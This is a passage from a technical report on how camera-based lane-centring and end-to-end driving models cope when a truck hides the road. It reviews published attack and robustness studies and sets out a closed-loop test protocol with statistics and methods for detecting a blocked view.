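The recordings also show that other faults could easily be mistaken for a blocked view. In a sharp left-hand bend, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 m wide to the right, as a car would if it had not seen the bend. Wang and colleagues traced the error to the steering, which did not build up lateral acceleration as fast as the bend required, probably because of safety limits on torque or on how fast the steering angle may change. In another recording, a car on white pavement with white markings drifted 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left while a large truck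 was passing on the left. The poor contrast of the markings caused the drift, and the truck made it dangerous. Investigators of a suspected blocked-view failure therefore need the camera image, the detected lines and the steering command for the same moment.

Some evidence suggests that one good lane line is often enough for lane keeping. Where a lane split in two and the markings on one side changed, a Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed in the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that its software followed the unchanged line on the left. At a merge, where the markings on the right changed, the Ioniq 5 moved 0.4 m to the left and its lane keeping later switched off. The two cars drove on different stretches of road, so this is not a fair comparison of their software. Still, the results suggest that systems differ in how they use a partial view, which is what a truck ahead usually leaves.

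### When a needed cue leaves the picture

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, describe a failure closer to the attack's mechanism. Their model, TransFuser++, drives in CARLA, an open-source simulator. It takes a camera image and a lidar scan, which measures distances with laser pulses, and outputs a target speed and a path of ten points spaced 1 m apart. It has no explicit memory of earlier images.

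In one scenario, a construction site blocks the car's lane on a road with oncoming traffic. The car waits for a gap, moves into the oncoming lane and starts to pass the site. While the traffic cones around the site are in the camera image, the model's predicted path leads back to the original lane. Once the car has moved far enough for the cones to leave the image, the predicted path continues straight in the wrong lane, and the car often hits oncoming traffic.

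The car still has the same reason to return to the right-hand lane, but the model has lost the cue it used to do so. This is the same kind of error as losing track of a bend when the last clear frame drops out of memory, and it occurred in closed-loop driving, where it affected the steering. The lidar still detected the cones, so the model had the information it needed but relied too heavily on its camera to use it.

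This case differs from a blocked view because nothing hid the cones; the car drove past them. TransFuser++ also stores no earlier images, so the experiment can't show how much memory would have been enough. Zimmerlin and colleagues call the failure common but give no rate for it. The model otherwise drove well, with an average driving score of 85 out of 100 on 400 short routes, so good general results don't rule out this error.

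In the same study, TransFuser++ learned by imitating a rule-based program that knows the position of everything in the simulator. By default, this program braked for pedestrians who were still mostly hidden behind a parked vehicle, which gave the model little to learn from because it could not see them. When the researchers changed the program to brake later and harder, with the pedestrian in plain view, models trained on the new data hit about a quarter as many pedestrians.

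That remedy does not work for a bend hidden behind a truck, because the demonstrator must start steering before the road comes into view, whereas it can delay braking until a pedestrian appears. If the training data show a car turning correctly into a hidden bend, a model without memory is trained on an image of the back of a truck paired with a steering command that has no visible reason. Only the earlier frames, or the truck's own movement, can explain the command. A model may therefore need both examples of blocked bends and enough memory to learn from them.

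### One image against five

In *Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Haavaldsen, Aasbø and Lindseth (2019) trained two networks, one with memory and one without, to imitate CARLA's built-in autopilot. The one without memory computed its controls from a single image. The other used the same image-processing layers, followed by a recurrent layer that took in five observations, three frames apart. Both learned in one simulated town and then drove a fixed route in another town ten times.

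In ten runs each, the single-image network completed the route twice and covered 56 per cent of it on average, while the five-observation network completed it five times and covered 81 per cent. With so few runs, the difference in completed routes could easily be luck. If the two networks were equally good, seven successes would be split at least this unevenly about one time in three.

Haavaldsen and colleagues also report that when another vehicle hid most of the scene, for example when the car followed it closely through a turn, the network with memory "seemed to be able to use past predictions as a guide". The single-image network had more trouble in traffic. This is the closest the literature comes to observing the blocked-view problem, but it is an impression from watching the runs. The researchers did not count or time the blockages, or measure the steering error during them.

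Memory seems to have helped more with speed than with steering, judging by the failures that were counted. The single-image network rear-ended other vehicles 1.2 times per run, against 0.1 for the network with memory. This difference is expected, because a single image can't show how fast a gap is closing. After turns, the single-image network failed to find its lane 0.7 times per run, against 0.5 for the network with memory. Relative to the distance they covered, the two networks touched lane lines about equally often, between 3.5 and 4 times per full route. If the memory did preserve the shape of a hidden road, it had little effect on lane keeping overall.

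For anyone comparing models today, the most useful result may be that the two models performed almost equally on recorded images but very differently when they drove. Their average errors on recordings from the second town were 0.023 and 0.022, yet one had twelve times as many rear-end collisions as the other. The gap was larger in closed-loop driving because a model's mistakes there affect the situations it faces next.

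An attack that succeeds on recordings can also fail to affect a car's driving. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70 per cent of the time could still leave the complete driving system unaffected. Tracking, planning and control can compensate for many perception errors. If a lane detector loses the lines behind a truck, a driving test is therefore still needed to find out whether the failure affects the car's driving.

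This limits what we can conclude from *SIGMA-Lane*, which has the most detailed measurements of occlusion and memory. Its lane detector, also called SIGMA-Lane, uses gates to keep features from blocked parts of the image out of its memory. The researchers compared it with another lane detector, OMR, on video frames grouped by how much of the lane was hidden. The two did about equally well in lightly blocked frames. In moderately and heavily blocked frames, SIGMA-Lane's predictions overlapped better with the true lanes, by 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1.

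The researchers also deliberately corrupted the memory along the edges of the objects that hid the road. The rate of missed lanes rose from 0.162 to 0.182 in the version with gates and from 0.236 to 0.367 in a version without them, an increase more than six times as large. State contamination is therefore measurable, at least in lane detection. No car steered by these predictions, so the tests don't show how many of the missed lanes would have mattered.

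### Brief and continuous disturbances

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied how a driving model performs when only some of its frames are bad. They tested two research models, Transfuser (the predecessor of TransFuser++) and Interfuser, on a single 1,130 m CARLA route with heavy traffic. Both models combine three cameras with lidar and plan from current sensor readings. The simulator ran at 20 frames per second.

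The researchers simulated three attacks on the cameras and left the other sensors alone:

- Blur, of the kind that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser.
- Ghost objects, which are small changes to the pixels that make an object detector see things that aren't there.
- Coloured stripes, which electromagnetic interference can produce between the image sensor and the processor.

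Each attack affected every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. Blur gave the clearest results.

| Model | Blurred frames | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions | Red lights run | Mean distance from lane centre |
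|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | none | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.23 m |
| Transfuser | every 11th | 36 | 100% | 2 | 0 | 0.22 m |
| Transfuser | every 4th | 18 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 0.13 m |
| Transfuser | all | 0.13 | 65% | 11 | 3 | 1.47 m |
| Interfuser | none | 74 | 74% | 0 | 0 | 0.14 m |
| Interfuser | every 11th | 70 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.19 m |
| Interfuser | every 4th | 26 | 75% | 1 | 1 | 0.10 m |
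| Interfuser | all | 1.5 | 9% | 2 | 1 | 5.13 m |

Blurring every fourth frame caused Transfuser to have three collisions on a route it had previously driven without fault, even though an unblurred frame arrived 0.05 s after each blurred one. The penalty of 0.18 implies that it hit one pedestrian and two vehicles.

But these were failures to stop or give way. The cars kept to their lanes about as well as before, and on average slightly better when every fourth frame was blurred. This fits the formula for lateral deviation, in which a steering error lasting a few hundredths of a second moves a car a few millimetres at most. The tests with intermittent bad frames are therefore evidence that such frames can cause crashes, but not that they will make a car leave its lane.

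The runs with continuous blur are closer to a long blocked interval, and lane keeping did collapse in them. Interfuser spent 45 per cent of its driving outside its lanes and got stuck after about 100 m. Transfuser was outside its lanes for 3 per cent of its driving and averaged 1.47 m from the lane centre. Both had working lidar throughout. But blurring all three cameras removes far more than a truck does, because it also obscures the nearest lane lines, the kerb, the traffic lights and the truck that a car could follow. The blur lasted for the whole drive, so the experiment doesn't show how many seconds a model could have kept its lane.

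The other two attacks gave erratic results. With severe stripes, Transfuser barely left its starting point when every frame was affected, got a perfect score when every fourth frame was, and fell to 21.6 when only every eleventh was. Interfuser scored 100 under some of the stripe attacks but 74 without any attack, because it drove so cautiously in the undisturbed run that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the disturbance covers something important at a critical moment. Randomness in the simulator is another likely reason. The scores are exact products of a few penalties, which suggests that each setting was run only once, and a single unlucky encounter with a pedestrian halves the score. The ranking of the settings is therefore not very reliable, but the collapse under continuous blur is too large to be luck.

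When bad frames alternate with good ones, even a quarter-second memory window always contains a clear view, and a model could learn to discount the bad frames. During a long blockage, the newest frames are all similar, and the few remaining clear frames are about to leave the window. Success against intermittent disturbances would therefore not show that a model can handle a truck blocking the camera's view.

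Sahu and colleagues also built a detector. It takes the images from the left, centre and right cameras at the current moment and one step earlier, and a small network condenses each image into 64 numbers. One transformer block then checks whether the three overlapping views are consistent with each other, another checks whether the current and earlier images are, and a final layer labels the newest images as normal or as one of the three attacks. The researchers trained the detector on 11,210 samples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another, all of which it classified correctly. The best competing detector classified 98.1 per cent correctly. It had 23.5 million parameters and took 0.26 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.1 million parameters and 0.16 milliseconds for the new detector.

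The detector's perfect score applies to attacks it had seen in training, in the same simulator, from an attacker who did not try to evade it. It would probably miss a truck blocking the view entirely, because it checks for inconsistencies between cameras and between consecutive frames. All three cameras show the truck, and a truck that keeps pace with the car looks almost the same 0.05 s later. At best, the detector could react when the truck first enters the picture, but every ordinary cut-in produces that change too.

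### Attacks carried on another vehicle

In several experiments, researchers added visual content to the attacking vehicle, which drove ahead of the target car. That vehicle takes up much of the camera's picture, as in a blocked-view attack, but a plain truck lacks the added content.

DiPalma, Wang and colleagues computed a pattern for the back of a box truck that disrupts camera-based obstacle detection. They designed it over a range of frames so that it would keep working as the view of the truck changed. Their videos show it affecting a complete driving system in a simulator. The pattern makes the software misjudge the truck itself, which matters for braking. By contrast, software following an ordinary truck may detect it perfectly and still lose track of the road. The experiment confirms that the rear of a truck is a large and influential part of the image, but it provides no evidence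 about lane memory.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) presents JackZebra, an attack that uses a screen on the rear of a vehicle to divert a camera-based driving model from its route. The picture on the screen can change during the drive. The model is end-to-end, meaning that one network turns camera images into driving decisions. The victim vehicle still appears to drive normally, and its passengers may not notice that they are heading to a destination the attacker chose. The main difficulty was sustaining the influence through a long drive.

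JackZebra shows that information displayed on the vehicle ahead can outweigh the rest of the scene for a long time, at least in the model tested. The attack depends on showing the model something it responds to. Simply blocking the view doesn't give an attacker that control, so the result doesn't show that an unmarked truck could have the same effect.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, the experiment with a fixed pattern, is the most informative about time. Its painted vehicle appeared to move in a way it did not, and the illusion stayed coherent from frame to frame. One use of the attack was to stop the other car from overtaking. A single false position would have achieved less, because the software combines its observations over time and tends to filter out a reading that fits nothing before or after it. The software accepted the false positions because together they looked like plausible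 movement.

Requiring agreement between frames does not protect the software against an ordinary truck that blocks the road, because every frame shows the same solid obstacle in nearly the same place. The camouflage also worked better at short distances, at low relative speeds and when the vehicle filled more of the image, which are the conditions in which a truck hides the most road.

The camouflage made the software misjudge another vehicle's movement, whereas a blockage hides the road from the camera. The camouflage would affect lane centring mainly in a model that steers by following the vehicle ahead.

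### How fast false lane cues move openpilot

The best evidence that bad lane information can change how openpilot itself steers comes from attacks on the road surface. The oldest of these, *Dirty Road Can Attack*, used a printed patch that made the lane appear to bend. The researchers generated new camera images as the simulated car left its course, so each steering error affected the software's next camera input. The patch achieved its effect in under a second, well below the average driver reaction time of 2.5 s. In *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) then injected attack traces into the lane centring of a real car, so the test included the actual steering motor and its delays.

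A blocked view would usually cause a failure more slowly than a patch, because a patch can simulate a bend of any sharpness, while a truck only hides the real one. At 30 m/s, a car that steers straight on takes 1.4 s to use up its 0.9 m margin in a bend of 1,000 m radius, and 1.0 s even in a 500 m bend. Failure times from patch experiments are therefore pessimistic for blocked views in gentle motorway bends, and nobody should quote them as measurements of blocked views.

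*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tested openpilot with more ordinary kinds of misleading road surface. The researchers connected the software to the CARLA simulator and compared pairs of scenes, one clean and one with an added feature such as road damage or tyre marks. The speed limit was 45 mph (20 m/s). They counted a disturbance as successful if the car moved more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 s. Road damage met this criterion in 92.31 per cent of frames. Tyre marks repeatedly caused the software to misread the lane, and the car eventually hit a wall.

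These results show that openpilot's steering can go badly wrong in closed-loop driving when the picture of the lane is misleading, even without a specially designed pattern. However, the figure of 92.31 per cent is a rate of noticeable deviations, and the collision with the wall is better evidence of danger. A car 1.8 m wide that has moved 0.285 m from the middle of a 3.6 m lane still has about 0.6 m of room on that side. At this speed, very small steering errors also meet the criterion, such as a constant heading error of 0.33 degrees or a curvature error equal to a bend of 4,400 m radius.

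By the same criterion, blocking the view at the start of a bend would soon count as a success. A car that drives straight on at 20 m/s as a bend of 1,000 m radius begins is 0.285 m off course after 1.2 s and about 1.25 m off after 2.5 s. This is a geometric calculation that assumes the model has nothing left to steer by. In the road-damage tests, the lane was in view but the software misread it. Behind a truck, the software might do better by following the truck or the nearest stretch of lane line, or worse because it has less to go on.

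Tests on comma's hardware have not settled the matter. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) aimed pulsed light at the camera of a comma 3X, the company's previous device, from 3 m away, which produced a dark horizontal band in the image. The researchers compared video recorded with and without the light and noted whether openpilot displayed a green path, a red path or none. Because the car was parked throughout, they could measure damage to the image but not any effect on steering. A test that put a large board in front of a parked openpilot car would have the same limitation. The display might change, but the test could not show whether the software would miss an approaching bend.

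## How to test a system's tolerance of a blocked view

To show that short memory causes a failure, a test must let the software steer, hide the road for a known time, and then change only the memory length. Most of this work should be done in a simulator. Traffic recordings can make the blockages realistic, and a closed track can confirm the most important results. The steps are to record the system's memory, choose the roads, set the blockages, drive, measure, and find the cause of any failure.

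### Recording the memory

The tester first notes the software version, the number of frames in its window and the time between them. Openpilot 0.11 uses ten frames at 5 per second. The tester also records anything else that carries information about the past, such as an input for recent curvature, along with the car's lateral delay. The simulator must then supply images as the car would. When Gao and colleagues compared models, they gave each one the camera positions, frame timing and motion data that it had in training.

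Each run must start early enough to fill the memory with clear views. *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the road-damage tests on openpilot, started the car only 5 to 10 m before the altered stretch of road. At 20 m/s, a car covers 10 m in half a second. A test of a two-second memory needs at least 40 m of clear road at that speed, plus some distance for the car to settle in its lane.

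Some standard benchmarks can't measure long memory. NAVSIM, which scores driving models on recorded scenes, rebuilds a model's history from four frames for every query, as *AR-WAM* (2026) points out. *AR-WAM* instead ran each model through 138 complete recordings in order and let it keep its history. The paper excluded from the comparison the 32 per cent of frames in which the recorded car moved less than 1 m in the next 4 s. A blocked-view test needs the same filter, because a car waiting behind a truck produces long blockages and no steering errors.

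### Choosing the roads and speeds

One straight road and one bend of 1,000 m radius, each driven at 20 and 30 m/s, are enough to begin with. The two speeds help to separate the effects of memory and preview, because memory runs out after a fixed time and preview after a fixed distance. If the camera can see 80 m ahead before the truck cuts in, the car covers that distance in 4 s at 20 m/s and 2.7 s at 30 m/s. The slower runs are therefore better for isolating the effect of a two-second memory, while the faster runs show how serious the consequences are.

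A simple rule is to time the blockage so that the car reaches the bend halfway through it, and to check that the last clear frames showed the bend. If the car is already turning when the truck cuts in, the software can manage by holding its last curvature, and if the bend begins after the view has returned, the blockage hardly matters.

The straight road serves to catch drift from a small initial heading error, steering towards false lines on the truck, and needless warnings.

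### Taking blockages from traffic logs

*DRIFT* gives a procedure for finding candidate blockages in recordings of vehicle positions. The researchers used recordings of German motorways, roundabouts and intersections. For each frame, the procedure takes the position of every heavy vehicle relative to the chosen car, Δx and Δy on the map, and rotates it by the car's heading ψ:

distance ahead = cos ψ · Δx + sin ψ · Δy

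distance sideways = −sin ψ · Δx + cos ψ · Δy

The method flags a frame if at least one heavy vehicle is between 0 and 90 m ahead and less than 18 m to either side. It then joins consecutive flagged frames into runs and adds 2 s before and after each run. At 20 frames per second, a truck that stays in that area for 80 frames gives a 4 s run and an 8 s window to study. The truck hid the lane for at most 4 s of that window.

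The 18 m limit is loose, because it spans five motorway lanes. A truck far off to the side counts, and two trucks that pass one after the other can merge into a single run. For lane centring, the tester should keep only trucks in the car's own lane and work out the gap to each truck's rear. If the log records the position of a trailer's middle, a 14 m trailer logged at 17 m ahead has its rear about 10 m away. The line-of-sight rule then gives the length of lane line still in view. The tester could count a blockage from when that length falls below 30 m, which happens at a gap of about 22 m on a straight road, until it rises above 30 m again.

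The 2 s before each run are just enough to fill openpilot's window. The 2 s afterwards are too short to observe a recovery, so 5 s or more would be better.

The result is a list of real blockages with their lengths, gaps and speeds, which the tester can use to judge how often each case in the grid below occurs. A log doesn't show what would have happened next if the car had steered differently. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (2026) rebuilt 40 real cut-ins in a simulator by copying the starting positions and letting simulated drivers take over, but warns that such replays do not establish robustness in realistic driving. For a blocked view, the simulated truck should at least keep the recorded gap when the test car slows down, because otherwise the car would uncover the road just by braking.

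The hidden area also depends on the truck's shape. Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TruckV2X*, simulated an articulated truck with a trailer 14.25 m long, 2.71 m wide and 4.40 m high. The hidden share of a circle of 30 m radius was under 30 per cent for a passenger car, about one and a half times as large for the truck driving straight, and over 70 per cent with the trailer at 90 degrees to the tractor. A rigid box is therefore a poor substitute for an articulated truck at a junction, but it is adequate in a bend of 1,000 m radius, where the trailer turns by less than 1 degree relative to the tractor.

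In the same simulations, the truck typically hid 10 to 30 road users from a nearby car. Other vehicles can show where the road goes, so a test on an empty road omits both the cues a truck would hide and those that would stay visible in the next lane. Xie and colleagues counted hidden objects rather than lane lines, mostly at speeds below 8 m/s, so a motorway test still needs the line-of-sight calculation.

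### The test grid

The test has 32 cases, which combine four blockage lengths (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 s), two roads, two speeds, and full or partial hiding. For partial hiding, the truck drives 20 m ahead in the middle of the lane, and the nearest lane lines stay visible up to about 28 m. For full hiding, the simulator also removes the markings, kerbs and barriers that would remain visible beside the truck. A single truck rarely hides this much, but these cases show how well the system performs from memory alone.

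The table gives the expected peak deviation in the bend if the view is fully blocked and the car drives straight until the view returns. The values come from the earlier formula, with a lateral delay of 0.3 s and a corrective acceleration of 1 m/s².

| Blockage | Clear frames left at the end, out of 10 | Peak deviation at 20 m/s | Peak deviation at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7 or 8 | 0.1 m | 0.3 m |
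| 1 s | 5 | 0.2 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | 0 | 0.5 m | 1.4 m |
| 4 s | 0 | 1.5 m | 4.5 m |

A car that uses its full two seconds of memory should stay close to the middle of the lane in the first three rows. In the last row, its memory runs out just as the bend begins, and if the software then steers straight, the deviation should jump to the values in the table. A rise in failures once the blockage lasts longer than 2 s is the first sign of short memory.

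Longer blockages are harder for other reasons too, so failures in them do not prove that short memory is the cause. Changing only the memory window gives stronger evidence. With a one-second window, the car should also leave its lane in the two-second blockage at 30 m/s. With a four-second window, the four-second blockage at 20 m/s should become harmless, because the last clear frames showed 40 m of the bend. The longer window may not help at 30 m/s, because those frames showed only 20 m of the bend, over which the lines shift by about 20 cm. If the same tests fail whatever the window, short memory is not the cause.

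It is hard to change only the length of the memory window. Blanking out older frames in a finished model is quick, but the model may never have been trained on blank frames. Retraining with the same data and the same time between frames is a cleaner test. Even then, a model may work best with the window length it started with. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a 5 s history gave the best results on one measure, and attributes this to the original model's training.

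Scores also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Gao and colleagues trained their final model three times and got scores of 0.902, 0.908 and 0.912. They treated any difference below 0.020 as unresolved, even when they averaged three runs. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) offers a good pattern for the driving tests. It compares single-frame and multi-frame models on the same routes with the same random seeds, so that each model encounters the same situations.

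### Controls with the lines in view

Every blocked run needs a matching control run in which the same truck drives the same route but the lines stay visible. In the simplest version, the truck is 60 m ahead, and the camera can see the lines up to about 83 m away. In a second version, the truck stays close but straddles the left-hand line, which leaves the right-hand line in view. If the car also fails here, something about the truck other than the blocked view may be causing the failure. A third set of runs has no truck.

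Without control runs in which the view is unblocked, a tester can easily blame a blockage for ordinary bad driving. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, openpilot came within 0.07 m of a lane line in one scenario with no attack. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, LMDrive, a driving model that takes instructions in words, met the failure criterion 77.5 per cent of the time on altered roads, but also 11.25 per cent on clean ones.

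### Driving in a simulator and on a track

All the simulator runs should be closed-loop. Holding the speed constant at first helps, because braking behind the truck gives the system more time and may hide a steering fault. The tester can then repeat the runs with normal speed control to see how the whole system behaves.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, show how to extend testing to a real car. They applied 72 kinds of disturbance to camera images and laser scans in three stages. First, they altered recorded data and compared the software's outputs. Then they replayed recordings on the car's own computers to check whether the alterations were fast enough. Finally, they altered the live sensor data while a Volkswagen Passat drove itself at 20 km/h. Camera alterations had to take less than 33 milliseconds per image, and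 5 of 42 were too slow.

The last stage suggests a much safer blocked-view test than driving behind a real truck. On an empty closed track, the computer can insert a virtual truck into the camera images. This blocks the software's view, but the safety driver can still see the road, and there is nothing ahead to hit. The virtual truck has to move correctly as the car turns, so it is harder to add than rain or blur.

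Testers can also run a track test at low speed. At 10 m/s, a bend of about 110 m radius requires the same lateral acceleration as the 1,000 m bend at 30 m/s, so a car that continues straight drifts out of its lane in the same time. However, the preview lasts three times as long at the lower speed, so this test suits checking the memory window but not the limits of the camera.

If a physical blocker is necessary, it should be one that can't hurt anyone. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a braking test in an empty parking lot, where a rope pulled a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board from behind a parked vehicle into the car's path. A lane-centring test needs a moving blocker, and a lightweight panel on a towed frame is safer than a truck. Both tests need a trained driver with a hand on the wheel, a wide run-off area and a fixed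 deviation at which the driver takes over.

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what matters. Position data should come from the simulator or precise satellite positioning, because the car's own lane detection fails in the same frames as its steering.

- Peak lateral deviation is the largest distance between the car's centre and the lane centre, from the start of the blockage until the car has recovered.
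- Time to lane crossing runs from the start of the blockage until the side of the car reaches the line. If the car never crosses, the tester records that and doesn't invent a time.
- Recovery time runs from the return of the view until the car has stayed within 0.2 m of the lane centre for 2 s. In bends where the control runs are less accurate than that, their normal range is a fairer target.
- A missed warning is a lane crossing without an alert early enough for the driver to respond. The tester has to fix the required lead time beforehand and count needless alerts in the control runs too.

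Many studies use a single threshold instead. Zhang and colleagues counted a disturbance of openpilot as successful if the car moved more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 s. They attributed this limit to US traffic policy but took it from *Dirty Road Can Attack*, whose appendix explains the source of both numbers. The distance is half the difference between the widths of a narrow local lane and a Toyota RAV4 including its mirrors. The figures imply a 2.7 m lane and a 2.13 m car. For the same car in a 3.6 m motorway lane, the limit is 0.735 m.

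The 2.5 s is the sum of 1.75 s to perceive a hazard and 0.75 s to act, both figures from a California handbook for commercial drivers. The appendix also cites British and American guidance that uses 3 s, and a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40 per cent of drivers failed to avoid a crash 6.2 s after the system stopped working. A driver who relies on the software may need far longer than 2.5 s.

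The criterion is useful for comparing studies, but it is not a universal safety limit. A car that swerves 0.5 m in a wide lane fails even if it stays inside the lane. A car that drifts at a steady 0.1 m/s passes because it has moved only 0.25 m after 2.5 s, although it would cross the line of a motorway lane after about 7 s. A better limit is the room that the car has in the test lane, checked against the full record of its position.

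### Finding the cause

When the car leaves its lane, the tester should compare the road's true curvature, the curvature the software requested and the curvature the car drove at each moment. If the request was right and the car didn't follow it, the fault lies in the steering. If the request was wrong, the timing of the error and how it changes with a different truck or window length help distinguish between expired frames, contaminated memory and wrong weighting.

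If a car deviates by about 1.4 m during a two-second blockage at 30 m/s, this suggests that the software steered straight even though its memory window still held clear frames. Replacing those frames with ones that show the opposite bend will confirm whether the model uses the earlier frames. If it doesn't, a longer window alone probably won't help.

### How many runs are enough

A few successful runs prove very little. If a system fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n runs without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record is

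p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 runs without a failure, the failure rate p could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After five, the number of repeats per case in *LanEvil*, it could be as high as 45 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the system fails in fewer than one in a hundred blockages of that kind takes 299 runs without a failure. Even a 1 per cent failure rate could be too high. If 30,000 cars each met one such blockage a week, drivers would have to correct 300 failures a week.

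The runs also have to differ. A simulator that repeats a scene with the same random seed may produce the same result 299 times, which provides no more evidence than one run. Light, road surface, truck colour, gap and starting position should all vary within realistic limits.

Running each of the 32 cases 20 times, with one control for each run, takes 1,280 runs, or about seven hours of simulated driving for each window length at 20 s per run. Many more runs should then go to the cases that matter most. The best cases for comparing window lengths are those in which the original system sometimes fails. In the 40 rebuilt cut-ins, the agent without memory already avoided a collision 87.5 per cent of the time, so the researchers considered the lack of benefit from memory weak evidence either way.

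### Results that mislead

Replaying a recording without feedback can make a blind system look competent, because the recorded car had a human driver who saw the road and steered round the bend. However badly the software steers, the next frame shows the car in the right place, and the car's measured motion can reveal the bend. Information stored from earlier drives can also hide the loss of camera images. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a model's current camera images with stored information from the same place. On NAVSIM's short test, which doesn't feed the model's steering back into its images, the model scored 91.1 out of 100, against 93.7 with its cameras. The loss was much larger in closed-loop tests. A blocked-view test should therefore use roads for which the model has no stored information.

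Recordings are also a poor way to rank disturbances. Lambertenghi and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.56) between a camera model's errors on recorded images and its failures on the road. None of the five worst cases on recordings was among the five worst on the road. Two of their disturbances resemble a blockage. On recordings, cutting patches out of the image caused an average squared steering error of 1.62, while pasting objects into it caused an error of 0.25. Yet on the road, the car failed at the three highest of five strengths for both. Their model steered from single images on a street without lane markings, so the study did not test the effect of memory length.

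Simulated images can also make a sound system look bad. Gao and colleagues ran the unmodified openpilot model in 433 scenes reconstructed by computer from real drives, and it scored zero in 247 of them. They attributed much of such models' poor performance to the unfamiliar images. In *LanEvil*, a lane detector trained on real images scored between 77 and 97 out of 100 on real test images but only 48 to 58 on simulated ones, though part of that drop came from shadows and other disturbances in the simulated set. If the control runs fail this often, the tester has to improve the simulator or adapt the model before attributing failures to the truck.

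A car may also do well in the test by following the truck round the bend, with no memory of the road. To detect this, the tester can have the truck move 0.4 m to one side within its lane during the blockage. If the car makes the same move, it was following the truck.

An average can hide the one run in which the car leaves the road. If 99 runs have a peak deviation of 0.1 m and one has 3 m, the mean is only 0.13 m. Lambertenghi and colleagues found a similar problem within single drives, where a change in white balance caused an average squared steering error of just 0.01 but shifted the steering command by as much as a sixth of a turn of the wheel. They calculated average deviations only from runs that did not fail, and reported the failures separately. Anyone who reads such an average without the failure count will think a system is safer than it is. For each case, a report should therefore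 give the number of lane crossings and the worst run alongside the average.

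## Recognising a blocked view and returning control to the driver

In a Level 2 car, the driver is supposed to correct the software's mistakes. But a driver following a truck smoothly down the lane may have no reason to suspect that the software can no longer detect the road. The software therefore has to detect that it lacks evidence about the road early enough for the driver to take over.

### Why a dirt detector misses a truck

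Software can detect a dirty or covered lens from the image alone. Dirt blurs edges, lowers contrast and stays at the same pixels while the scenery moves. The software can divide the image into tiles and raise a fault when too many of them stay blurred or unchanged for several seconds.

This check does not flag a truck ahead as a blockage. The truck's rear has sharp edges, lamps and a number plate, and at 10 m it fills a little under a quarter of the width of a 60-degree image, while the scenery on either side keeps moving. A plain white trailer door that keeps pace with the car looks a little like a stain, but a threshold low enough to catch it would also raise a fault in every traffic jam.

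A better check measures how far along the lane the camera can still see the road. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, define the hidden area as every part of the map that no object occupies and that the car's sensors can't see. They leave detecting that area to other software, but their definition suits steering well because the reliable preview ends where the planned path first enters the hidden area. The line-of-sight rule can give this visible distance from the gap to the vehicle ahead, which speed control already needs to estimate. A system could flag a blocked view whenever the car would cover the visible stretch of line in less than 1 s, which at 30 m/s means a gap of less than about 22 m.

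The check fails if the software stops detecting the truck. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, openpilot lost the vehicle ahead at a gap of about 2 m, after false distance readings had let the car get that close. A check based on vehicle detection would then have found a clear road. The software should therefore keep a vehicle on record until the camera has seen it move away or has seen open road in its place, and should not accelerate before then.

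### Confidence, disagreement and elapsed time

A drop in lane confidence gives a warning that does not depend on detecting the truck. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) studied an older version of openpilot whose network gave each lane line a confidence score. The score dropped sharply as the car approached a printed patch on the road, but stayed fairly stable in normal driving and under noise that did not affect the steering.

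They did not test a truck, and behind one the score might hardly fall. The nearest stretch of line usually stays in view, so the network can be rightly confident about that stretch with no evidence about the road beyond it. A separate uncertainty for each point along the line is more useful. Jiao and colleagues estimated this for 192 points by adding two variances:

σ²_total = σ²_data + σ²_model

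The network predicts the data term, which is the spread it expects in the data. The model term is the spread among 20 repeated predictions, each made with a random fifth of the units in certain layers switched off. Uncertainty grew with distance, so the farthest point with an acceptable value is a second estimate of the preview distance. The model term is meant to detect unfamiliar images, but the back of a truck is familiar, so most of the warning would have to come from the data term.

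Disagreement between frames is another clue. The road doesn't change shape, so two predictions for the same stretch should match once the software has allowed for the car's own movement. A single mismatch means little, but a running sum can separate a lasting disagreement from a passing one:

S_new = max(0, S + δ − b)

Here δ is the disagreement at the current frame and b is the amount that normal driving produces. The safety-interventions study used this sum to decide when a backup model should replace openpilot's commands. Suppose the view is blocked, and the older frames imply a curvature of 0.001 per metre while the new ones imply a straight road. With b = 0.0003, each blocked frame adds 0.0007 to the sum, so a threshold of 0.002 triggers the alarm at the third blocked frame, or after 0.6 s at 5 frames per second. If only one frame is bad, the sum returns to zero over the next three.

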